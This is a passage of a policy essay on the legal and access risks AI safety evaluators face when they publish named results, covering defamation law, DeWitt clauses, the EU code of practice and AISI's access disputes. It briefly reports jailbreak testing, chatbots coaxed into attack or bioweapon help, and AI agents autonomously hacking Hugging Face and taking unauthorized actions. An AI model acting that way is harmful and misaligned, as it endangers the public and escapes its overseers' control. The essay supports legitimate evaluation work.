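An evaluator that names a developer, perhaps because it reported a problem privately and the developer didn't fix it, could be sued. The greatest risk usually comes from the agreement the evaluator signed to get access, because publishing even an accurate result can breach it. If the evaluator signed nothing and its result is accurate, the developer has much less to sue over, although defending against even a weak lawsuit can be expensive.

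### Confidentiality agreements and terms of service

A confidentiality agreement binds the evaluator that signs it and sometimes its individual staff. To win a claim, a developer generally has to show that the agreement covered the information and that the evaluator disclosed it without permission. The evaluator can dispute either point or argue that the information was already public. The developer doesn't have to show that the report was false. If the developer has the right to approve the report, as OpenAI did with METR's reports, publishing without approval may be a breach even if the text reveals little.

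An evaluator that tests a public model without a negotiated agreement still accepts the developer's terms of service when it opens an account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) found that leading AI companies' terms prohibited independent testing for most sensitive model flaws. For example, a ban on requesting weapons instructions may have no exception for researchers testing whether the model refuses. The company can respond to a violation by closing the account or taking legal action.

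This kind of breach happens during the test, before the evaluator publishes anything. Naming the model mainly gives the company evidence, because the company learns that somebody tested its product and can search its records for the account that ran the test.

Trade-secret law can apply even without a contract. In the US, a developer generally must show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret, that the secrecy had economic value, and that the evaluator obtained or disclosed the information improperly. Finding a weakness by testing a publicly sold product doesn't normally count as improper, but publishing a training method learned in confidence could. A company's name isn't a secret if its model is on sale, though the existence of an unreleased model may be.

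### How database companies banned named benchmarks

Some software companies have banned customers from publishing test results. In 1982, David DeWitt, a database researcher at the University of Wisconsin, published a study comparing the speed of several databases, in which Oracle's did badly. DeWitt told eWeek that Larry Ellison, who ran Oracle, called his department head and demanded that the university fire him, but the university refused.

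Oracle then added a clause to its license that barred anyone from publishing benchmarks of its databases without its approval. Other companies copied it, and such terms became known as DeWitt clauses. According to Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021), these clauses are a primary reason that published comparisons often don't name the databases. Wheeler, in *The DeWitt clause's censorship should be illegal*, argues that they also keep research from starting, because researchers know they couldn't publish the results.

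Publishing an anonymized benchmark still breaches a clause that bans publishing any benchmark of the product, though anonymity makes the breach harder for the company to notice and prove.

Some companies have dropped these clauses. Databricks removed its own in 2021, and the database company PlanetScale has done the same, according to Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking*. Dicken adds that many cloud companies still restrict comparisons. Google's terms let customers test its Spanner database but not publish the results without written consent, according to *DeWitt Clause*, a post on a Google developer forum. Amazon terms quoted by Small Datum (2020), a blog about databases, let Amazon test its customers' products and publish the results even if the customers' own terms forbid it.

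The AI companies' terms that Longpre and colleagues described in 2024 mainly restricted what testers could ask a model, not what they could publish. But companies can change their terms at any time, and an evaluator that reaches a model through a cloud service may also have to accept the cloud company's rules on benchmarks. AISI, CAISI and METR have all published named results for public models. If any of those models came with a DeWitt clause, its developer doesn't appear to have enforced it against them.

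### Product disparagement and defamation in the United States

A company that objects to a published result can sue for defamation, which covers false statements that harm its reputation, or for product disparagement, which covers false statements about its goods that cause financial loss. In either case, the organization that published the result is the most likely defendant. For a safety result, the company would generally have to prove that the statement was false.

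The company may also have to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and has little to do with ill will. The company must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

Two of the leading cases arose from tests by Consumers Union, the nonprofit that published the magazine *Consumer Reports*. In the first, the magazine wrote that the sound of individual instruments tended to wander "about the room" when played through Bose loudspeakers. Bose sued when Consumers Union refused to retract the statement, according to the summary of the US Supreme Court's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc* (1984). A trial judge found this one statement false and made with actual malice, and the court awarded Bose $115,296 plus interest, according to the First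 Circuit's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of U.S., Inc*.

Bose lost on appeal. The Supreme Court ruled that appeals judges must examine the evidence of actual malice themselves instead of deferring to the trial court, and it found the evidence insufficient. The ruling offers some protection to an evaluator that makes an honest mistake in describing a result.

The second case was more worrying for evaluators. In 1988, Consumers Union tested whether the Suzuki Samurai, a small SUV, rolled over too easily. Two of its regular drivers took the car through the standard course 37 times without tipping it, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (2003). The organization's technical director, who wasn't a test driver, then tipped it onto two wheels on his tenth run. Consumers Union redesigned the course with a sharper turn to reproduce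 that result. Only the Samurai tipped on the new course, which it did several times, and the organization's magazine rated it "Not Acceptable".

Suzuki sued in 1996, after the magazine mentioned the rating in an anniversary issue, and argued that Consumers Union had rigged the test. A former employee testified that the magazine's editorial director had told a driver, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will." Suzuki also had some support from the federal road safety agency, which had written in 1988 that the test procedures had no scientific basis and that any similar vehicle would probably roll over under the right conditions.

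The trial court dismissed the case, but a divided appeals panel revived it, ruling that a jury should decide whether Consumers Union had acted with malice. Eleven judges on the wider court wanted to reconsider the ruling but were outvoted. Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for them, pointed out that the magazine had told its readers about both courses and how the Samurai had performed on each. He argued that readers could judge for themselves whether the test was fair, and that a publisher who accurately discloses the facts behind an opinion shouldn't be liable for it.

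The Supreme Court declined to hear *Suzuki v. Consumers Union*. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Supreme Court denies review Suzuki v. Consumers Union*, groups supporting Consumers Union warned that the lower court's ruling put "virtually any product evaluation" at risk. The two sides later settled, and in a note attached to its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2013), Consumers Union wrote that it had retracted nothing and paid Suzuki nothing. But by September 1999 it had reportedly spent more than $10 million defending itself against Suzuki and another carmaker, Isuzu. The two carmakers had spent more than $25 million.

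AI evaluators often work as Consumers Union did, trying a different approach when a model refuses a harmful request. AISI's testers have kept going until they found a universal jailbreak. This is a sound way to look for weaknesses, since an attacker would do the same. But in a lawsuit, the developer could present the repeated attempts as a sign of bias and quote any messages in which staff celebrated when the model failed.

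Kozinski's opinion was a dissent, so it doesn't guarantee protection, but it suggests a sensible precaution. An evaluator can state how many attempts it made, when it changed the test, and how other models did on the new version. If a developer insists on redacting the evidence for a conclusion, the evaluator loses part of its best defense against a claim that the conclusion is unfair.

US law also leaves open whether a company must prove actual malice in every product disparagement case. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Actual malice and product disparagement*, the Supreme Court didn't rule on this directly in Bose's case because Bose hadn't disputed the standard on appeal. It also says the Ninth Circuit declined to settle the question in Suzuki's case. An AI developer could therefore argue that it needs to prove less.

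### The Defamation Act in England and Wales

English law was long considered favorable to people and companies that sue over their reputations. *Defamation Act 2013* (Wilson, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) quotes Lord Sumption, then a Supreme Court judge, who wrote that Parliament had sought to change rules that favored reputation too heavily over free expression. The act applies only in England and Wales.

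Under section 1 of the UK Parliament's *Defamation Act 2013* (2013), a for-profit company suing over a statement must show that it caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. The act sets no minimum figure. A developer whose sales are growing quickly might struggle to show that a published test result caused such a loss. A small developer that lost its main customer the week after publication would have a stronger case.

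If the developer passes this test, the evaluator has several possible defenses. One is to prove that what it published was substantially true. Suppose it reported that a model complied with 30% of harmful requests when the correct figure was 28%. It could probably still use this defense, but not if it had tested one company's model and printed another company's name.

Even then, the evaluator might have a public-interest defense under section 4 if it could show that the statement was on a matter of public interest and that it reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. The court must consider all the circumstances and make allowance for editorial judgment. An evaluator that had repeated the test and asked the developer for comment could more easily show that its belief was reasonable. Evaluators therefore have a legal reason to show a developer the draft, but they don't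 have to give the developer a right to approve it.

A judgment such as "the safeguards are weak" may also qualify as honest opinion under section 3. The evaluator must indicate the basis of the opinion, in general or specific terms, and the opinion must be one an honest person could have held on the facts that existed at the time. A redacted report could meet the first condition by describing its evidence in general terms.

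Section 6 protects peer-reviewed statements in scientific or academic journals, unless the publisher acted with malice. The journal's editor and at least one other expert must have reviewed the statement's scientific merit independently before publication. This defense is of limited use to AI evaluators because they publish most of their results on their own websites.

The act treats reports by governments and nonprofits differently when other people repeat them. A newspaper that fairly and accurately summarizes material a government has issued to inform the public can claim qualified privilege, a defense that generally fails only if the newspaper acted with malice. Coverage of an AISI result that names a developer could qualify. A newspaper summarizing a report from a nonprofit such as METR would usually need a different defense, such as public interest.

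Two other sections would help an evaluator facing a case like Suzuki's. Section 8 generally starts the time limit for suing over a repeated statement from its first publication, unless the publisher repeats it in a materially different way, such as much more prominently. Suzuki sued over a reference to a rating that was eight years old. Section 9 prevents courts from hearing a case against a publisher based outside the UK unless England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate place for it. A developer would therefore find it difficult to sue California-based METR in London.

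### Account suspensions and computer-misuse law

Computer-misuse laws in the US and the UK make it a crime to access a computer without authorization. The person who runs the test bears the risk of prosecution, and publishing the developer's name doesn't change whether the access was authorized. A tester who gets around a ban or breaks into other customers' data is in much greater legal danger than a customer who asks a chatbot a forbidden question, because the customer has at least been allowed to use the chatbot.

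In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined as testing a system solely to find or correct security flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm. An AI evaluator can't be sure that the policy covers its work, because a model's biased advice or flattery may not count as a security flaw. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing, since it only guides prosecutors.

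Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments that AI companies could make to fill these gaps. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith safety research that followed its published rules for reporting weaknesses. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also promise not to suspend the researchers' accounts. Companies could let universities or nonprofits decide which researchers qualified, or give researchers a transparent way to appeal a suspension.

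The proposal grew partly out of the researchers' own experience. They described colleagues who shared findings only with close contacts, or who studied less dangerous problems because they feared how a company would react. These reports came from informal discussions, so they don't show how many researchers were afraid. But researchers do risk losing their accounts, and Longpre and colleagues cited a case in which some lost theirs without warning or explanation.

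In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan attacks. One company suspended an investigator's account after the tests, according to International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The company presumably didn't know it was dealing with the GAO, so it was probably reacting to the conversations rather than retaliating. Evaluators could lose access in the same way, whether or not they name the company.

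### Promises to evaluators in the EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes something close to a safe harbor. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, for monitoring serious risks. Models that qualify as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing model are exempt.

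The companies also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing their findings. In return, the evaluators must meet five conditions:

- They don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission.
- They don't intentionally access or use confidential user data unlawfully, and they delete any that they come across.
- They don't intentionally use their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety and security.
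- They don't use their findings to threaten the company or anyone else.
- They follow the company's published procedure for disclosing weaknesses.

That procedure can't let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after it learns of the findings. A longer period is allowed only if exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase the risk. The code doesn't require evaluators to hide the company's name.

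The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories, and xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter only. It doesn't list Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

The promise also has limits for evaluators working with companies that did sign. It appears in the rules on monitoring models already on the market, and companies set the criteria for choosing evaluators, so an outsider who tests a model without being chosen may not have the same protection. The chapter also preserves existing confidentiality obligations when companies pass evaluators' reports to EU regulators, though it calls for evaluators to keep control over publishing their findings.

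It is unclear how the code fits with contracts like OpenAI's. Under the code, an evaluator could receive a model version with few safeguards that the public never gets and publish its findings without retaliation, but it might need written approval to publish under the contract extracts that OpenAI has released.

### Government evaluators

Government institutes face less risk from defamation suits than nonprofits do, at least in the US, where people can sue the federal government for many kinds of harm but not for libel or slander. However, government institutes have stricter duties to keep secrets. A US federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can face criminal charges. In the UK, a company that gives AISI information in confidence could sue if AISI disclosed it.

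Governments must also respond to requests for information from the public. Someone could ask AISI, for example, which models it called Green and Purple in 2024. The UK's Freedom of Information Act exempts information that a public body obtained from someone else in confidence, and information whose disclosure would harm commercial interests. The second exemption doesn't apply if the public interest in disclosure is greater. The US Freedom of Information Act also exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a person or company.

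These exemptions fit documents a developer hands over better than results an institute produces itself. AISI ran its own tests on public models, which it reported under color code names, so it would find it hard to argue that it obtained the results from the developers in confidence. It could still argue that naming the models would harm the developers' commercial interests or its own work. A government body that uses code names therefore can't promise developers that their identities will stay secret.

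The GAO avoided many of these duties by testing as an ordinary customer. In its November 2026 report, it named the four chatbots and found that all of them eventually supplied information that could help someone plan an attack. But it did not say which chatbot produced which result, and it withheld the prompts, because it was concerned that others could repeat the experiments. The results also weren't directly comparable across all four chatbots, because it had given two of them one attack scenario and the other two another.

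Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026) says the GAO's report included responses from all four companies. Anthropic questioned whether the tests showed any advantage over an ordinary internet search. OpenAI objected that the GAO hadn't consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators and other sources did. Printing such objections lets readers weigh them and gives a company less reason to complain that the evaluator ignored its side.

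### Lawsuits and threats so far

No AI developer is widely reported to have sued an evaluator, or threatened to, over a named safety result. This is weaker evidence of low legal risk than it may seem, because a legal threat may never become public, and an evaluator that drops a finding after a threat has little reason to announce it.

Developers have mostly responded publicly to named results by disputing them or promising improvements. After researcher Peter Garrigan reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could be manipulated into giving information about biological weapons and assassinations, the company opened an internal investigation and contacted him directly, according to Mediafax's *AI-ul chinezesc care a stârnit îngrijorare*.

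Suing could also hurt a developer, because it would draw attention to the result and the evaluator's lawyers could demand internal records about the model's safety. Companies sometimes sue anyway. Suzuki sued Consumers Union, but its magazine had told people not to buy the company's car, and few AI evaluations are that blunt.

Developers have reason to worry about lawsuits from third parties. In 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. The nonprofit alleged that about 700 agents had taken part, a figure that METR and Redwood Research had reported in August. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit". The case shows how a report that names a developer can supply facts to people who want to sue it. That may be one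 reason, besides protecting trade secrets, that developers want to check what evaluators publish.

Testers also seldom give legal risk as their reason for withholding a name. David Relman, a Stanford biosecurity expert, tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company and found that it explained how to modify a dangerous pathogen and use it in an attack. He refused to identify the company or the pathogen because he feared that someone might try the attack, according to Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*. The company had hired him, so he may also have owed it confidentiality, but he did not give that as his reason.

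### What a code name changes

A code name protects an evaluator from some claims better than others.

| Possible claim | What the claim depends on | Effect of a code name |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of confidentiality | Whether the evaluator disclosed protected information | None, unless the agreement allows anonymous publication |
| Breach of a DeWitt clause | Whether the evaluator published a benchmark of the product | The breach is harder to prove |
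| Breach of a usage policy | What the tester did during the test | The tester is harder to find |
| Defamation or disparagement | Whether readers take a damaging statement to be about the company or its product | Helps only if readers can't identify the company |

A company can sue for defamation over a statement that doesn't name it if reasonable readers would understand that the statement was about it. A label such as "Model B" therefore offers little protection if other details in the report identify the model. It may be enough that people in the industry can identify it, even if the general public can't.

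A code name can create a legal claim that a real name would have prevented. If readers wrongly conclude that Model B belongs to another company, that company may have grounds to complain about a result for someone else's model. In *E. Hulton & Co v Jones* (1910), Britain's highest court upheld damages for a man who shared his name with a character a newspaper said it had invented, because readers thought the article was about him. A wrongly suspected developer would find it harder to win today, because a court would also apply the serious-harm test and the newer defenses.

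Code names can discourage lawsuits. To sue over a result for "Purple", a developer would have to reveal that it made Purple, which many companies would prefer not to do.

Pseudonyms are least useful when the evaluator has promised to keep technical facts secret. Suppose a developer tells an evaluator in confidence how its filter detects questions about biological weapons. If the evaluator publishes the method in a report on "Model A", it has broken its promise even if nobody identifies the developer. If the agreement covered only the method, the evaluator could lawfully have named the developer and reported that the filter failed, as long as it left out the method.

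## Whether naming costs an evaluator its access

Pre-release access is mostly voluntary, so a developer that dislikes a published result can refuse to let the evaluator test its next model. If developers often did this, naming them would leave the public knowing less about future models.

Events since 2024 give this argument only weak support. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let evaluators test new models after being named in unflattering results. Anthropic did withhold a model from AISI in September 2026, but the reasons made public concern US government policy. But governments and evaluators seldom disclose refusals, so other developers may have withdrawn access without outsiders knowing.

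### When a developer would refuse

Developers benefit from outside testing. The AI Security Institute has described working with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. The companies gave it in-depth access for this work, including tools and details of safeguards that they don't make public. A developer may also gain goodwill from governments and can tell customers that outsiders examined its model.

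The developer weighs the value of all this, B, against qC, where q is the chance that the test produces a bad result under its name and C is the harm such a result would do to the developer. If it considers nothing else, it takes part when B > qC.

The table applies this rule to five made-up developers, with invented numbers. Each would gain $4 million from testing. A bad result would cost a developer $10 million if the evaluator named it and $1 million if the evaluator used a code name.

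| Developer | Chance of a bad result | Expected cost if named | Takes part if named? | Expected cost under a code name | Takes part under a code name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 10% | $1 million | Yes | $0.1 million | Yes |
| Birch | 20% | $2 million | Yes | $0.2 million | Yes |
| Cedar | 30% | $3 million | Yes | $0.3 million | Yes |
| Dogwood | 50% | $5 million | No | $0.5 million | Yes |
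| Elm | 70% | $7 million | No | $0.7 million | Yes |

If the evaluator names developers, Dogwood and Elm, the two most likely to have a serious problem, decline to take part. The average chance of a bad result is 20% among the other three, compared with 36% among all five. Anyone who took the published results as representative of the industry would think it much safer than it is. With code names, all five take part and the average is accurate, but a customer can't tell which results are Ash's and which are Elm's.

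Once Dogwood and Elm have left, Cedar may leave too, because it would rank last in every comparison. If ranking last raised the cost of a bad result to $15 million, Cedar's expected cost would be $4.5 million, and it would leave.

This model makes refusal look more attractive than it usually is because it leaves out what happens after release. An evaluator that Elm turns away can buy access to the finished product, find the same weakness and publish Elm's name anyway. Elm would then get the bad publicity without the chance to fix the problem first.

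Refusing an evaluator access works better when customers can't get what the evaluator needs, such as a version without the usual safeguards, or when the developer never puts the model on general sale. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, so an evaluator without Anthropic's permission had no other way to use it.

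A developer can also influence evaluators without refusing anyone outright. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that developers control who gets into access programs, which lets them favor research that fits their own priorities or is "less commercially threatening". That same year, many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that testing practices suited companies better than the public or regulators, according to Computer Weekly. These findings show that developers have the power to reward agreeable evaluators, but not that they have used it to punish an evaluator for naming them.

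### When silence counts against a developer

Economists have a well-known answer to the worry that weak sellers will hide, which is that buyers should assume the worst about a seller that could prove the quality of its goods but says nothing. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* both reached this conclusion in 1981.

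To see why, suppose each of the five invented developers knows its own chance of a bad result and can prove it by taking a test, and that readers can see who took one. If nobody did, readers would assume that each developer's chance was the average, 36%. Ash, Birch and Cedar all have lower chances than that, so they gain by taking the test.

Readers now know that the holdouts are Dogwood and Elm and that their average is 60%. Dogwood's true figure is 50%, so the average makes it look worse than it is, and it takes the test too. That leaves Elm, and readers can work out that its figure is 70% without a test.

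Refusal therefore has its own cost, R, and a developer takes part when B + R > qC. With the numbers in the table, Dogwood would return if R were just over $1 million, and Elm would return if it were just over $3 million.

This works only if readers know who refused. METR gave up that condition in its Frontier Risk Report by letting companies leave without an announcement. The UK government has also withheld this information. A parliamentary question reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, declined to say, citing commercial and security sensitivities. The question followed Grossman and Milgrom's logic almost exactly, but without an answer nobody could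 apply it to the other four companies.

Readers also have to rule out innocent reasons for refusing. Suppose Birch, with its 20% chance of a bad result, stays away only because its government told it to. Readers see that Birch, Dogwood and Elm are missing but don't know why, so they assume each has the average chance of a bad result for the three, about 47%. Dogwood, which has no such excuse, now looks slightly better untested than it would tested, so it has no reason to agree to testing.

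A third condition is that somebody cares whether AISI has tested a model. If customers buy the best-performing model regardless, R is close to zero, and AISI could lose access by naming developers.

### Refusals before AISI had named anyone

The first reported refusals of access came before AISI had published any test results. If naming drives developers away, refusals should come after named results.

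At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, nine leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing models before deployment. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that only Google DeepMind had given AISI pre-deployment access, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. AISI published its first results a month later, using color codes instead of names.

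Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave Politico a different reason for withholding access. He said AI companies couldn't jump through hoops in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Meta may have had other motives, but it could hardly have been reacting to a named result, because none existed.

AISI's access then grew as it began naming models, starting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024. By June 2026, it had named several more of Anthropic's models. That month, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

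This sequence shows that developers can refuse an evaluator that names nobody and later accept one that names them. It doesn't prove that naming is harmless. AISI became better known over those two years, which made its approval more valuable, and it worked with an American partner that the developers also wanted to please. Access might have grown even faster if AISI had kept using colors instead of names.

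### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

The timing of Anthropic's refusal in 2026 seems at first to fit the argument well. In early August, AISI's incident report attributed most of the unauthorized actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5. On September 1, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it. ITPro described this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, although Politico's 2024 report suggests it had happened at least once before.

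Anthropic's announcement suggests that AISI lacked access for a different reason. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access. The Indian Express reported that AISI confirmed, in a letter published that month, that no organization outside the US had the model. Anthropic would not have needed to exclude every other foreign organization to punish AISI.

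The US also limited foreign access before the August incident report, so the report can't have caused those limits. In June, the US imposed temporary export restrictions that kept foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as ITPro reported.

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, "because they're American companies," and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

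Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on September 22. Business Standard, summarizing the Bloomberg report, treated the request as a change in US policy, although the official said nothing was new. Both accounts could be true if US officials previously finished their own reviews early enough for AISI to test a model before its release.

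The dispute was short. The administration had withdrawn the request by October 11, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times based on Telegraph reporting. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* also relied on the Telegraph, which credited the reversal to lobbying by Narayan, by then the minister for AI.

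On October 12, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't name the others. The Gemini example is weak evidence of whether the companies had changed course, because reports of the White House request mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders still couldn't tell from his announcement whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

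Nobody involved has publicly given naming as a reason for any of this. Anthropic's treatment of other evaluators also makes that motive unlikely, though a company or government might hide it. According to ITPro, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to American testing organizations similar to AISI. In October it gave METR nearly the same access as an employee, although METR names developers and had publicly disputed one of Anthropic's risk reports in May. The evaluators' nationality explains this pattern better than a dislike of being named.

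The July incident, in which AISI's tests affected real people and organizations, might also have made a cautious company or official hesitate to hand over a more powerful model. There is no public evidence that anyone did. Such an objection would be to how AISI ran its tests, so printing "Purple" in place of "Mythos 5" wouldn't have answered it.

### OpenAI after the August report

The August report also named OpenAI, and OpenAI did not end AISI's access. In September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that "only last week" AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release. At least some of that testing therefore took place several weeks after the report.

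Neither side appears to have said publicly when access began, so OpenAI may have agreed to the test before it saw the report. But OpenAI did not withdraw access after AISI named it. Withdrawing would have been awkward by then, because Anthropic's refusal was already in the news and a second refusal would have drawn attention.

Later events provide clearer evidence. On September 28, AISI published its findings on Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations. On December 1, it reported that Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI spent five months building the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. The models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. Ordinary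 customers don't get these versions, so OpenAI was presumably still cooperating after two unflattering reports in two months.

A record result in hacking is only partly bad news for a developer, though, because it alarms governments but also advertises the model's abilities. A named report that OpenAI's defenses against biological misuse had failed in 10 minutes would be harder for the company to tolerate, because it would not help sell the model.

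The evidence is also biased, since Anthropic and OpenAI appear often in named reports partly because they have cooperated. A developer that saw what happened to them and quietly decided not to take part would not appear in AISI's publications. The two companies' cooperation therefore can't show how many others naming has discouraged.

AISI has its own reasons to be careful. Mint reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a September letter to a parliamentary committee about Mythos 5.1 that "trusted relationships" enabled the institute to test a range of leading models. Counting how often developers refuse access would miss any report that an evaluator softened to keep their trust.

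### Proposals to name the developers that refuse

The House of Commons committee proposed a way to discourage developers from refusing access. In its May 2024 report, it asked the government to confirm which models AISI had been unable to test, and why. If a developer had refused access, the committee wanted the government to name the developer and publish its justification for refusing. The committee thought any refusal would break the agreement reportedly made at Bletchley Park.

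It also wanted the government to say which models AISI had tested before release, what the tests involved and what they found. It asked whether developers had changed their models as a result, and whether any had declined a change that AISI requested. The answer to that last question would have exposed any developer that gave AISI access and then ignored its findings.

Greg Clark, the committee's chair, repeated the call for the next government to name developers that didn't submit their models, according to National Technology News' *MPs say government must 'fundamentally change' the way it thinks about AI*. A general election was weeks away, so it was a new government that replied, in January 2025. According to Whittaker's summary in *Governance of AI*, the government said that AISI was working with several developers but that many details were commercially sensitive and couldn't be published.

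The government has mostly kept to that position. In Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026), Narayan answered a March 2026 question about xAI's chatbot but refused to comment on which models AISI had tested or received. The exceptions have tended to favor the government. Officials volunteered that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, and Narayan named Gemini 4 Argon himself. De Zoete acknowledged the gap over Mythos 5.1 only in a month when the press was already reporting it.

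Commercial sensitivity is a good reason not to reveal that an unreleased model exists, but a weaker one once the model is on sale, because competitors would learn very little from whether AISI had tested it. A complete list of tested models would also largely reveal which developers had refused testing, because there are few leading developers and readers would notice who was missing.

A bare list of names could be unfair. In September 2026 it would have shown Anthropic as refusing to have Mythos 5.1 tested, when Politico's reporting suggested that Anthropic was going along with its own government's wishes. The committee's proposal deals with this by requiring the developer's justification as well as its name. Readers could then tell a company in Birch's position from one in Dogwood's, if the stated reason was true and somebody could check it.

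Naming developers that refuse access may also discourage new companies from making promises that could later expose them to public criticism. The committee could accuse a developer of breaking a promise only because the developer had made one at Bletchley Park.

### Compulsory access and audits

A legal duty to allow testing would make the developer's consent matter less. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that testing is meaningful only if the law also gives a public body power to approve models before they go on the market. In July 2026, the institute called for a dedicated UK regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it identified harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

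Successive British ministers have offered less. In its January 2025 reply, the government promised to put AISI on a "statutory footing". The law firm Wiggin explained that the purpose was to strengthen AISI's role in leading "voluntary collaboration" with developers. This did not amount to a power to compel them. When asked that July whether AISI would receive statutory powers, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, promised no new ones. She replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

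The question came up again after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in a letter dated September 4, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. AISI's access agreements were still voluntary when he spoke in October.

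Even a strong British law might not have helped with Mythos 5.1. Britain has no major AI developer, so its main leverage is threatening to keep a model off the British market. Anthropic wasn't offering this model there. A British order to hand it over would also have put Anthropic between two governments. Narayan acknowledged in October that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

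Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026.

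For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million. In the invented example, Elm would refuse a test to avoid an expected cost of $7 million, so even a small chance of such a fine would change its decision.

But the EU's powers do not replace routine testing before release. The AI Office can order an evaluation to investigate a serious risk across the EU, or when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether it is complying with the act. The act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a company puts a model on the EU market, so an evaluator that wants to see a model months before launch still needs the company's invitation.

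The act also determines who gets access, but not which developers are named publicly. Experts working for the Commission must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and the Commission has a large say in what the public learns. METR or Apollo would benefit from these powers only if the Commission appointed them, and they might then have less freedom to publish than they do now.

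Illinois requires developers to undergo outside audits, but such a requirement doesn't guarantee access for any particular evaluator. If a developer can choose its auditor, and both kinds satisfy the law, it has a strong reason to prefer one that reports privately over one that publishes named results. An audit requirement could then increase testing but send the work to the evaluators that tell the public least. Legislators can prevent this by specifying what every auditor must publish.

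## How lessons reach other developers with and without names

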